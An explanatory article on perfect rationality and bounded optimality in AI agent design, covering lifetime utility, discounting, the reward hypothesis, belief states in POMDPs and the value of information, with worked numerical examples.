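# Perfect Rationality and Bounded Optimality: Lifetime Utility, Limited Information and Limited Computation

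## Agents, environments and the four standards of rationality

Perfect rationality and bounded optimality are two standards for judging how well an agent acts. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a thermostat or a chess program. A perfectly rational agent acts in the way that gives the highest expected score over its lifetime, given the information it receives. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run. Both standards allow for ignorance about the world, but perfect rationality ignores the time and memory needed to make a decision.

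AI researchers inherited perfect rationality from economics and philosophy. The computer scientists Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed bounded optimality in the late 1980s and early 1990s because no real machine could be perfectly rational except in trivial environments.

### Percepts, actions and states

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) uses a mail sorter as its working example. The machine scans the address on each envelope and sends the envelope to a bin. The scanned image is a percept, which is what the agent receives from its environment at one moment. Sending the envelope to a particular bin is an action, and so is rejecting it. The state of the environment includes everything in it that affects what happens next, such as the envelope's correct destination, the contents of the bins and how soon the next envelope will arrive.

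Two functions tie these together. Time runs in steps. A transition function $f_e$ gives the next state from the present state and the agent's action, and a perceptual filter $f_p$ gives the percept from the present state:

$$X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t)), \qquad O(t) = f_p(X(t))$$

Here $X$ is the state, $A$ the action and $O$ the percept. The filter usually loses some information. For example, a hurried 1 and a hurried 7 can look the same on paper, so two envelopes with different destinations can produce the same image, and no computation on that image can tell them apart. A better camera doesn't always help. *Agents and Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook on artint.info, points out that even perfectly reliable sensors can give readings that are ambiguous about the world.

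Russell and Subramanian score the sorter with a utility function, which assigns a number to a whole history of states. The function rewards accurate sorting and penalises rejected envelopes and jams. A jam happens when the next envelope arrives before the machine has dealt with the current one. An environment and its utility function together make up a task environment. A designer who is unsure which environment the machine will face can instead use a set of environments, each with a probability.

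The score is part of the designer's problem, and the agent may not represent it at all. For example, a thermostat keeps a room pleasant by switching a heater on and off. The preference for a pleasant room is the designer's, and the thermostat arguably does not know about it (artint.info, *Agents Situated in Environments*).

### Agent function and agent program

One way to describe what an agent does is by its agent function, an abstract rule that gives an action for every possible sequence of percepts so far. One can picture this function as a table with a row for each sequence. With only ten possible percepts, the table has 1,110 rows after three time steps (10 + 100 + 1,000) and more than 10²⁰ after twenty, so writing it out is not a practical way to build an agent. The table fully specifies the agent's behaviour but not the internal process that produces it.

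The agent program is the code inside the agent. It runs on a particular machine, keeps some internal memory, and takes time. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the machine executes a finite number of instructions in each time step, updates the program's memory and outputs an action, which may be a null action if the program has not finished. So every program produces an agent function, but that function includes the delay while the program computes. If a program needs five steps to work out the right bin, its table has "do nothing" in the rows where it is still working, so it differs from a table that gives the right bin immediately.

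A household shopping agent from Poole and Mackworth's textbook illustrates another difference between an agent function and an agent program. Each day the agent receives the price of toilet paper and the number of rolls in stock. It buys four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen remain and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it buys a dozen if fewer than a dozen remain, and none if there are at least a dozen. This rule is an agent function, which the textbook calls a "transduction". One program for it stores the last 20 prices. The program could add them all up each day or adjust yesterday's average, and the orders would be the same. Another program uses less memory by storing only a running estimate, which it moves towards each new price. This estimate gives more weight to recent prices, so on some days the program will order differently. It therefore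 implements a different agent function, though one that may serve the household just as well.

Some agent functions have no program that produces them on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible if some program on the machine produces it, with each action at the right time. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires a program to produce the answer eventually.

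### Expected utility

All four standards in this field build on expected utility, which is easiest to explain with a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry uses one with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, or ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value is zero. Someone who cares only about the money should take the first bet and be indifferent between the second and no bet.

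Utility need not follow money, though. Suppose the €10 is your fare home, so that losing it is as bad as winning €20 would be good, and half as bad again. Put the utilities at −30 and +20. The even bet now has an expected utility of −5 and you should decline it. In general, for outcomes $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and utilities $u(x_i)$, the expected utility is

$$V = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

As Russell and Subramanian stress, perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because expected utility depends on what the agent believes when it chooses. For example, a person who takes a good bet and loses has not made a mistake.

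The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Frank Ramsey, in work published in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, gave it a formal footing by starting from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered gambles with known probabilities and set three conditions on an agent's preferences among them:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences do not run in circles.
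- If gamble P is at least as good as Q and Q at least as good as R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- If P is at least as good as Q, mixing each of them with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not reverse the order.

They proved that an agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if it assigned a utility to each outcome and maximised expected utility. The words "as if" matter because the theorem describes only the pattern of choices, not the work of arriving at them.

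### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and AI, encountered that gap in a 1934–35 field study of Milwaukee's recreation programme, which he recalled in his Nobel lecture (Simon, 1978). The school board and the public works department ran the programme together and kept disagreeing about how to divide money between playground maintenance and play supervision. The textbook answer is to shift money until the last dollar brings the same return in both uses. The managers could not do this because nobody had a measurable relation between dollars and results.

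Simon criticised the classical model of choice for requiring people to know all the alternatives, to know or be able to compute their consequences, to be certain how they will value those consequences, and to have a common measure for comparing them. People meet none of these requirements fully. In 1957 he introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power real organisms have.

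The complaint mixes two limits that need separate treatment. An agent may lack information, or it may lack the computing power to use information it already has. Expected utility theory handles missing information well by assigning probabilities to the unknown facts, but it does not account for limited computing power. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, retells an example from the statistician I. J. Good about a bet on the millionth digit of π. Because the digit follows from the definition of π, there is nothing to observe, and the theory would have a person stake any sum on 5, the correct digit, even if that person cannot work it out in time.

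Writers still use both "bounded rationality" and "perfect rationality" loosely. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) offers Simon's bounded rationality as a foundation for today's AI agents and lists limited information, limited computation and limited time together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of economic man, perfect rationality includes perfect foresight of consequences, whereas Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational agent has only its percepts to go on. *Agent Design Space*, on artint.info, likewise distinguishes perfect from bounded rationality by computation alone: an agent is perfectly rational if it reasons about the best action without regard to its limited computational resources. Simon's objection about limited computation therefore applies to both the economists' version and the AI version, but his objection about limited information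 applies only to the economists' version.

### From Good to Russell and Subramanian

Good had noticed by 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort. In 1971 he distinguished type I rationality, the ordinary maximisation of expected utility, from type II, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess player considers which lines of play are worth examining in the time left on the clock.

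AI had meanwhile taken a different approach. Under John McCarthy's 1958 definition, which used logic without probabilities, an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. Researchers built programs that could in principle find such an action, and postponed the work of making them fast.

The phrase "bounded optimality" comes from Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), which deals with medical decision systems. A system is boundedly optimal in this sense if it selects, from its available inference strategies, the one whose results are worth most after accounting for the loss from delay. For a patient in intensive care, that might be a slow, precise method while the patient is stable and a quick, rough one when oxygen runs short. Horvitz's later web page, *Bounded optimality*, describes the idea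 more broadly, as optimising a system's expected utility given its hardware and the range of problems it will meet, for instance over its lifetime, and traces this goal to the 1987 paper. However, the paper's formal statement concerns the choice of strategy for a given problem, which puts it closer to Good's type II rationality than to later definitions of bounded optimality.

Russell and Subramanian then formalised bounded optimality in 1995. They moved the optimisation from actions and deliberations to programs, because programs are what a designer controls. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains that this standard always has a solution, even if nobody knows which program it is. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, so one of them, or a small group of equals, must do better than the rest.

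### The four standards

Russell and Subramanian set out four standards side by side:

- A perfectly rational agent acts at every moment so as to maximise its expected utility, given the percepts it has received.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually computes the choice that was right when it began to deliberate.
- A metalevel-rational agent finds, for each decision, the best combination of computations and action, counting the cost of the computations.
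- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest expected utility among all the programs its machine can run.

Metalevel rationality is another name for Good's type II rationality. Suppose a smudged envelope reaches the mail sorter with another close behind it. A perfectly rational sorter immediately sends it to the bin with the highest expected utility, which may still be the wrong bin. A calculatively rational sorter makes the same choice, but possibly long after the belt has jammed. Russell and Subramanian suggest that for a chess program the delay could be 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel-rational sorter does exactly the reading computations that are worth their time on this envelope, though the definition ignores the time spent choosing them. A bounded-optimal sorter runs the program that does best over all the mail it can expect, though that program may well mishandle this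 envelope.

### Satisficing is something else

Simon's own remedy for limited computation, satisficing, is easy to confuse with bounded optimality. In satisficing, the decision maker starts with an aspiration level, which is how good an option ought to be, then looks through options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. The aspiration level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

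An example with invented numbers shows the difference between satisficing and bounded optimality. An engineer can fit the sorter with one of three reading routines. The quick routine reads 85% of addresses correctly and takes 0.2 seconds, the middle one reads 93% in 0.5 seconds, and the slow one reads 98% in 1.2 seconds. An envelope arrives every 0.8 seconds. An engineer who satisfices with an aspiration of 80% tries the quick routine first and accepts it. If these three are the only programs the machine can run, the bounded-optimal choice is the middle routine, the most accurate one that finishes in time. An engineer with an aspiration of 90% would also choose the middle routine. With an aspiration of 95%, no routine that finishes in time is accurate enough, so the engineer has to lower the aspiration or keep searching.

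Simon could fairly have replied that the engineer in the example is given all the options at the start. When options have to be found, someone must decide how long to look. In 1961 the economist George Stigler described a used-car buyer who searches until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. Simon had worked out an equivalent calculation for selling a house, but he thought it missed the point. A person who finds the original decision too complicated is poorly placed to estimate the marginal returns of searching, an estimate that satisficing does not require.

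He also counted finding an exact optimum for a simplified world as satisficing. He and his colleagues had studied how a factory should set production and employment when demand fluctuates. The full problem was often too hard to compute. Assuming that all costs are quadratic makes the best rule linear and dependent only on expected sales, so it is easy to calculate. This rule is optimal if the assumption holds, but in the real factory it is at best satisfactory. Bounded optimality differs here as well, because it scores a program by its performance in the actual task environment.

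Simon was still denying in 1991, in a passage Icard quotes, that the study of bounded rationality is a study of optimisation at all. Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes various real decision makers, but object that it never became a general account of how an agent should be built. They say one could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the rest of the design stayed fixed. Satisficing and bounded optimality are nonetheless compatible, because satisficing is a procedure and bounded optimality is a property of a program relative to a machine and a task environment. On a slow enough machine, the best program available may be one that satisfices.

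## Utility over an agent's whole life

Unlike an aspiration level, which applies to one choice at a time, perfect rationality applies to everything an agent does between its first percept and its last. Its definition must therefore specify how an agent function produces a whole life and how to score that life.

### From an agent function to a score

Start with an agent function $f$ and a single environment $E$, which comes with an initial state. From there, each state gives a percept, $f$ turns the percepts so far into an action, and the action leads to the next state, for as long as the agent lives. Russell and Subramanian keep chance out of this loop for simplicity, though their definitions extend to it. So $f$ and $E$ between them settle the whole sequence of states, which they write as $\text{effects}(f, E)$. The value of $f$ in $E$ is the utility $U$ of that history:

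$$V(f, E) = U(\text{effects}(f, E))$$

For a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with probabilities $p(E)$, the value is the average:

$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(f, E)$$

The perfectly rational agent for that set has the agent function with the highest average:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \text{argmax}_f \, V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

The maximum runs over all agent functions, feasible or not, so it does not depend on the machine. For tournament chess against a population of grandmasters, $f_{\text{opt}}$ is the way of playing that wins the most points on average, even if no computer could play that way.

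Because $U$ applies to the whole history, the score can depend on things that no single state shows, such as timing. Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline as mainly a feature of the utility function, not of the environment. A moment is a deadline if actions after it no longer change the score. With a starter's pistol, actions before the shot add nothing to the score.

$U$ also applies to states, not percepts, so the score can depend on facts the agent never perceives. As with the thermostat, the score is the designer's, and the agent need not represent it. In *Optimal agents*, a thesis on the same theory, Hay (2005) writes that the utility function captures "what we want", where "we" are the people the agent is for, and that an agent's expected utility measures how well it achieves that.

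### A device that lives ten steps

Consider a device with two buttons, a and b, and a life of ten steps. The world is in setting A with probability 0.6 and in setting B with probability 0.4, and it never changes. At each step the device can do one of three things:

- Press a, which earns one point in setting A and nothing in B.
- Press b, which earns one point in setting B and nothing in A.
- Look, which earns nothing, but the next percept then shows the setting.

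The points never appear in the percepts, so a device that only presses buttons gets no evidence about the setting. $U$ is the total number of points at the end. In the notation above, each of the two settings is an environment, and a few agent functions score as follows.

| Agent function | Score in A | Score in B | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press b | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Always press a | 10 | 0 | 6 |
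| Press a once, look, then press the matching button | 9 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Look once, then press the matching button | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the designer makes the device maximise only the current step's payoff. At the first step, the expected payoff is 0.6 for pressing a, 0.4 for pressing b and 0 for looking, so the device presses a. The next percept contains no new information, so the device keeps pressing a for all ten steps and earns 6 on average.

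Looking first earns 9, and no agent function does better. One that never looks can expect at most 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. One that first looks at step $k$ can expect at most 0.6 on each of the $k-1$ steps before the look, nothing at step $k$, and 1 on each of the $10-k$ steps after it. Its expected total is therefore at most $9.4 - 0.4k$, which is highest when it looks at the first step.

Whether looking first is better also depends on how long the agent lives. Over $n$ steps, an agent that always presses a gets a utility of $0.6n$, and one that looks first gets $n-1$. Looking first gives 1 rather than 1.2 over two steps and 2 rather than 1.8 over three, so it is better only if the agent lives for at least three steps.

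In setting A, the perfectly rational device does worse than one that always presses a, with 9 points against 10. That is no fault by the definition, which takes the average over both settings. The winning agent function is also very plain: look, then press the button that matches the percept. It contains no probabilities, points or utilities, because the designer has already done the arithmetic. (If the look sometimes showed the wrong setting, the device might have to look repeatedly and weigh the results.)

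### Adding up rewards

The device's score is a sum over steps, as most scores are in practice. The designer assigns each step a number, called a reward, and adds up the rewards.

Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a real example from health care, the quality-adjusted life year, which several countries use to decide which drugs and operations to pay for. A year of healthy life counts as 1, death as 0, and an outcome worse than death as a negative number. Assessors place other conditions on the scale by comparing them with gambles between the best and worst outcomes. If living with some condition is as good as a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death, a year of it counts as 0.7. Four such years add up to 2.8, slightly less than three healthy ones. Adding up the years assumes that a good year is worth the same whether it comes before or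 after a bad one.

The simplest sum ends at a known last step, called the horizon. The forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* gives the formula for a finite-lifetime version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal agent. From the present step $k$ to the last step $m$, the calculation alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over the percepts that might follow. It scores each possible future by the sum $r(x_k) + \dots + r(x_m)$, where $x_i$ is the percept at step $i$. This formula requires rewards that can be read from the percepts, and the ten-step device's points cannot be read that way.

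The same alternation, worked backwards from the last step, solves the device's problem. With one step left and the setting unknown, the best action is to press a, which gives 0.6. With two left, pressing a gives 0.6 now and 0.6 later, or 1.2, and looking gives 1. With three left, pressing a gives 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 and looking gives 2. Looking is also better for every longer life, and gives 9 over ten steps. Under a finite horizon, then, the best action can depend on how much time is left. If the device reaches the ninth of ten steps without having looked, pressing a is better than looking.

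Plain sums of rewards can fail to rank behaviors when a life has no known end. An endless device's expected total is infinite whether it looks first or presses a forever. Discounting solves this by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. Since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, always pressing a is worth $0.6/(1-\gamma)$ and looking first is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so looking is better if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. An endless device that has not yet looked faces the same problem at every step, so its best action no longer changes with age.

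At $\gamma = 0.9$ the two scores are 6 and 9, the same as for the ten-step life. The chance of survival explains why. Suppose the designer does not discount at all, but the device has a 10% chance of breaking after each step. The probability that it still works $t$ steps from now is $0.9^t$, so a reward at that step adds only $0.9^t$ times its size to the expected total. With a survival chance of $s$ per step and a reward of $r_t$ if the device is still working,

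$$\text{expected total} = r_0 + s\,r_1 + s^2 r_2 + \dots$$

This is a discounted sum with $\gamma = s$. The average life is $1/(1-s)$ steps, or ten steps when $s = 0.9$. A designer who also discounts for other reasons multiplies the two factors.

The equivalence holds only for a designer who cares about the expected sum. A designer who needs at least five points can rely on a device that looks first and lasts exactly ten steps. The breakable device has to survive until its sixth step to earn them, which has a probability of $0.9^5$, or about 59%. The equivalence also requires a constant chance of survival at each step, because if some actions are more dangerous than others, the discount depends on the action.

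Another way to score an endless life is by its average reward per step, which requires no choice of $\gamma$. Looking first averages 1 and always pressing a averages 0.6. But no finite stretch of behaviour affects the average, so a device that presses a for a thousand steps and only then looks also averages 1. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a finer comparison: one way of acting is better than another if, from some step on, its expected running total stays ahead. They prove that a higher average guarantees this and that, when the averages are equal, a higher bias does. The bias is the long-run gap between the expected total and the average multiplied by the number of steps. Looking at once is better than looking after a thousand presses because its bias is −1 rather than −401.

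### What a sum of rewards cannot express

$U$ can be any function of the history, so it allows for more than a discounted sum does. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

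| Behaviour | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, walk one step, then jump down | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

None of this looks irrational, but no fixed discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, with a reward for each action on each path, can reproduce it. Let $r_M$ be the reward for a step along the middle path. Walking one step there and then jumping is worth $r_M + 80\gamma$, which has to equal 70, so $r_M = 70 - 80\gamma$. Similarly, the reward for a step along the high path is $r_H = 60 - 70\gamma$. The difference $r_M - r_H$ is $10(1-\gamma)$. An endless walk is worth its reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$, so staying on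 the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more than staying on the high one, whereas in the table it is worth 50 less.

A discount that varies with the state and action does remove it. Pitis derives this kind of discount from seven axioms of rational choice over time. In the cliff example, a step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, so staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875. The axioms also allow a factor above 1 for some states and actions, provided the distant future is still discounted in the long run.

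Rewards with a fixed discount can pick out the perfectly rational agent, but they may be the wrong ones for choosing among programs a machine can run. Pitis also proves that, for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, some reward function gives the best way of acting its true utility and ranks it first, which is enough for the argmax that defines perfect rationality. The ranking lower down can still be wrong, as it is for the high and middle paths, and Pitis points out that a real agent may never find the best way of acting. If a machine can run only two programs, one that stays on the high path and one that stays on the middle path, the fixed-discount rewards would lead its designer to choose the middle one, which is worse.

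Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, have debated the broader question of whether all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward, as Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the answer depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a preference among gambles over finite histories. They prove that a reward and discount that depend only on the current percept and action can represent this preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms. They count von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions as the first four and call the fifth temporal γ-indifference.

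The fifth axiom is easiest to follow without discounting. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $A$ and $B$ be two ways for life to continue. Toss a coin between "$t$, then $A$" and "$B$ alone". The axiom requires this to be exactly as good as a coin toss between "$t$, then $B$" and "$A$ alone". In other words, the step is worth the same whichever future follows it. With a discount $\gamma(t)$ and a utility $u$, the requirement becomes

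$$u(t, A) + \gamma(t)\,u(B) = u(t, B) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

It follows that $u(t, A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A)$ is the same number for every continuation $A$. That number is the reward for $t$.

Ordinary goals can break this axiom. Suppose the designer of a two-step device wants it to press each button once, in either order. If it presses a first, b needs the higher reward for the second press, but if it presses b first, a does. No fixed rewards for the two buttons can meet both requirements. A utility on histories can express the goal by giving 1 to the histories ab and ba and 0 to aa and bb.

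The problem disappears if the reward may depend on the whole history so far. Let the reward at each step be the change in utility, $U(h_t) - U(h_{t-1})$, where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus a constant. So any utility on finite histories can be written as a sum of rewards, though this requires more memory. Often a little memory is enough. The two-step device, for example, only has to record its first press. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents with an added "stock", which allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

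Some goals cannot be expressed even as a utility on whole histories. Suppose a coin toss gives a device 0 or 1 points, and the device then chooses whether to add another point. The designer scores it by its expected total minus a penalty times the variance. Always adding a point gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Adding one only after a 0 gives a total of exactly 1 every time, which is better if the penalty is above 2. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case of this kind, attribute the problem to the fifth axiom, and suggest adding information to the state. Recording the first reward does let the device choose correctly here, but the variance penalty also violates the older axiom of independence, and more memory cannot fix that. With a penalty of 3, a certain 1 point scores 1 and a certain 0 points scores 0. Mixing each half and half with a certain 0 points turns the first into an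 even chance of 0 or 1 point, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the second still scores 0. The mixing reverses the designer's preference, so no expected utility can match it. A cautious designer can still build caution into $U$, for example by making the second point worth less than the first.

Limits on averages cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one expected total while keeping another above a fixed level can violate both independence and continuity. Some designers may also be unable to rank the outcomes at all. For example, someone designing an autonomous taxi has to trade off safety, punctuality and energy use, but may not think they share a common scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward cannot encode goals that involve such incomparable or incommensurable values. Perfect rationality has the same limitation,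 because $U$ gives every history a single number.

### Choosing the utility function

All of this assumes that the designer can write $U$ down. Russell concedes that little is known about how to specify utility over time. The mail sorter avoids this difficulty because its work, unlike many tasks, divides neatly into episodes. Each envelope is a fresh problem, and the utility of the whole history is the sum of the utilities for each envelope, so a program that does better on single envelopes also does better over a lifetime.

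Bowling and colleagues offer an algorithm that works out rewards and discounts from a designer's preferences. It sorts histories of one and two steps from worst to best, then finds, for each history, a gamble between the worst and the best that is equally good. It calculates the discount for a step by comparing the value of taking that step once with the value of taking it twice. If one press of a button is worth 1 and two presses are worth 1.9, the second press adds 0.9 times the value of the first, so the discount factor is 0.9. The calculation is fast, but the preferences must satisfy all five axioms and the designer must be able to judge the gambles. Pitis acknowledges a similar difficulty. The seven axioms in that work concern preferences among pairs of a starting state and a complete plan for acting from it, and there is no obvious way to get people to express such preferences.

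Small errors in the discount can matter a lot. Pitis calculates that raising $\gamma$ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant endless income worth over 10% more. The right number also depends on the length of a step, since a factor of 0.9 per second is about 0.95 per half second. A designer can't simply copy the discount that people use, either. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who concluded that the discounted utility model has little empirical support as an account of human behaviour. Pitis does not reject discounting on these grounds, because people regularly violate the axioms of rationality anyway. The choice of discount matters more in some tasks than in others. In the endless version of the two-button device, the perfectly rational device looks first for any factor between 0.61 and 0.99. With a factor of 0.59, it never looks.

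## Acting well without knowing the state of the world

A two-button device given its setting at the start would press the matching button ten times and earn 10 points. The best device without that information earns 9, because it must use its first step to look. It is still perfectly rational, since no agent function does better on the percepts it receives.

### Where ignorance enters the definition

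The rule "press a in setting A and b in setting B" assigns actions to states, whereas an agent function assigns an action to each sequence of percepts. The device's first percept is the same in both settings, so any agent function gives the same first action in both. The rule that earns 10 is therefore not an agent function for this device, so it is not in the set over which the argmax is taken.

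Until the device has looked, the average over environments decides which setting it should favour.

A perfectly rational device can lose much more than one point. Suppose the look is noisy and shows the right setting only 80% of the time. If the setting is B and the look wrongly shows A, the perfectly rational device presses a for the remaining nine steps and earns nothing, while a crude device that always presses b earns 10. The perfectly rational device was unlucky, but no other way of using its percepts would do better on average.

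### Belief states

With a noisy look, the designer has to work out how far to trust each reading. Bayes's rule gives the answer: multiply each setting's probability by the chance of getting that reading in that setting, then rescale so that the results add up to one. If the look shows A,

$$P(A \mid \text{reading A}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.857$$

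If the look shows B, the probability of B rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.727. That is lower than the 0.857 for A after a look that shows A, because B was less likely to begin with. Two looks that disagree cancel out and leave the probability of A at 0.6.

The agent's belief state consists of probabilities like these, given its percepts and actions so far. The definition of perfect rationality leaves out the time and resources that calculation takes, so a perfectly rational agent may not know the setting, but it always knows what its readings imply about it.

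Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain how to plan with belief states in general. Their framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which they took from operations research. It has a set of states $s$, actions $a$ and percepts $o$, and three functions. $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s, a)$ is the expected reward, and $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of percept $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If $b(s)$ is the old belief in state $s$, the new belief in $s'$ is

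$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o) \sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the percept is in that state. The denominator only makes the beliefs add up to one.

"Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" gives a small example with four squares in a row and a goal on the third. The other three squares look alike. When a robot tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks it. It starts on the first, second or fourth square, each with probability 1/3. If it tries to go east and does not see the goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot has good reason to think it is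 at the east end even though it has only seen squares that look alike.

A belief state contains everything in the agent's past that helps to predict the present state, so the best action depends only on the belief state and the time left. After nine noisy looks, the device could have seen any of 512 sequences of readings, but only the number of A's and B's matters, which leaves ten belief states. Storing only the most likely state would lose information the device needs. The most likely setting is A at a belief of either 0.6 or 0.857, but a device with nine steps left should look in the first case and press a in the second.

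### How often to look

More looks make the final choice more reliable but leave fewer steps to act on it. If the designer fixes the number of looks in advance, the device scores as follows.

| Looks before pressing | Chance of choosing the right button | Presses left | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 8 | 6.66 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 7 | 6.27 |

One look is the best of these options, but an agent function can also make a second look depend on the first reading. If the first reading is A, the device should press a for the remaining nine steps. The chance that the setting is A and the reading is correct is 0.48, so this case adds 0.48 × 9 = 4.32 to the expected score.

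After a B, pressing b nine times would contribute 0.32 × 9 = 2.88. Looking again contributes slightly more. If the second reading is also B, the device presses b eight times, which contributes 0.256 × 8 = 2.048. If the second reading is A, the belief is back at 0.6 with eight steps left. The device should then look a third time and follow that reading for the last seven steps, which contributes 0.16 × 0.8 × 7 = 0.896. The two cases add up to 2.944, so the best agent function scores 4.32 + 2.944 = 7.264.

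The gain is small and depends on the device's lifetime. If eight steps remained after a B instead of nine, looking again and pressing b immediately would be equally good.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through a higher-stakes problem in which an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. Listening once makes it 85% sure, which isn't enough.

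In the long version of the problem, the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one. The best rule is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the difference has to be five. At a difference of four, the agent is already 92% sure, which would be enough to open a door if this were its last step, but in a longer life it does better to listen again. An agent can follow either rule with a simple counter, so it can act well on uncertain evidence without a program that handles probabilities.

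### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected utility of the best decision with an observation, minus the expected utility of the best decision without it. Ronald Howard described this way of valuing information in 1966, using the example of a company bidding for a contract.

Suppose the company's costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2 million. The lowest bidder wins. Without further information, the company should bid 1.25 million, for an expected profit of about 281,000. Learning its own costs first would raise this only to about 292,000. Learning the rivals' lowest bid instead would improve its decision much more, doubling the original expected profit to about 562,000, because the company could bid just below that bid whenever it expected a profit.

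True information can also lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in has a utility of 8 whatever the weather. Going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining. This raises the expected utility of going out to 10, so they go out, find that it is windy, and get 6 instead of 8. Asking whether it was raining was still a good idea. There was a two-thirds chance that it wasn't, in which case they would go out with an expected utility of 10, and a one-third chance that it was, in which case they would stay in and get 8. The expected utility of asking first was therefore 9.33, which is 1.33 more than that of staying in without asking.

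Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a single agent that uses it properly. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Ramsey had already left the idea in an unpublished note and that Janina Hosiasson had published a version in 1931. Pettigrew adds that Hosiasson proved a more general result, that an observation is never a worse choice than another at the same price if it provides all the information the other does.

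The proof is short. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, writes it with acts $a_j$, states $s_i$ and possible results $e_k$. Let

$$g(k, j) = \sum_i P(s_i)\, P(e_k \mid s_i)\, U(a_j, s_i)$$

This is the part of act $j$'s expected utility that comes from cases where the result is $e_k$. An agent that chooses now must use the same act in all of these cases, so the most it can expect is $\max_j \sum_k g(k, j)$. One that observes first can choose a new act for each result and expects $\sum_k \max_j g(k, j)$. Let $j^*$ be the best act without the observation. For every result, the best act contributes at least as much as $j^*$ does, so

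$$\sum_k \max_j g(k, j) \;\geq\; \sum_k g(k, j^*) = \max_j \sum_k g(k, j)$$

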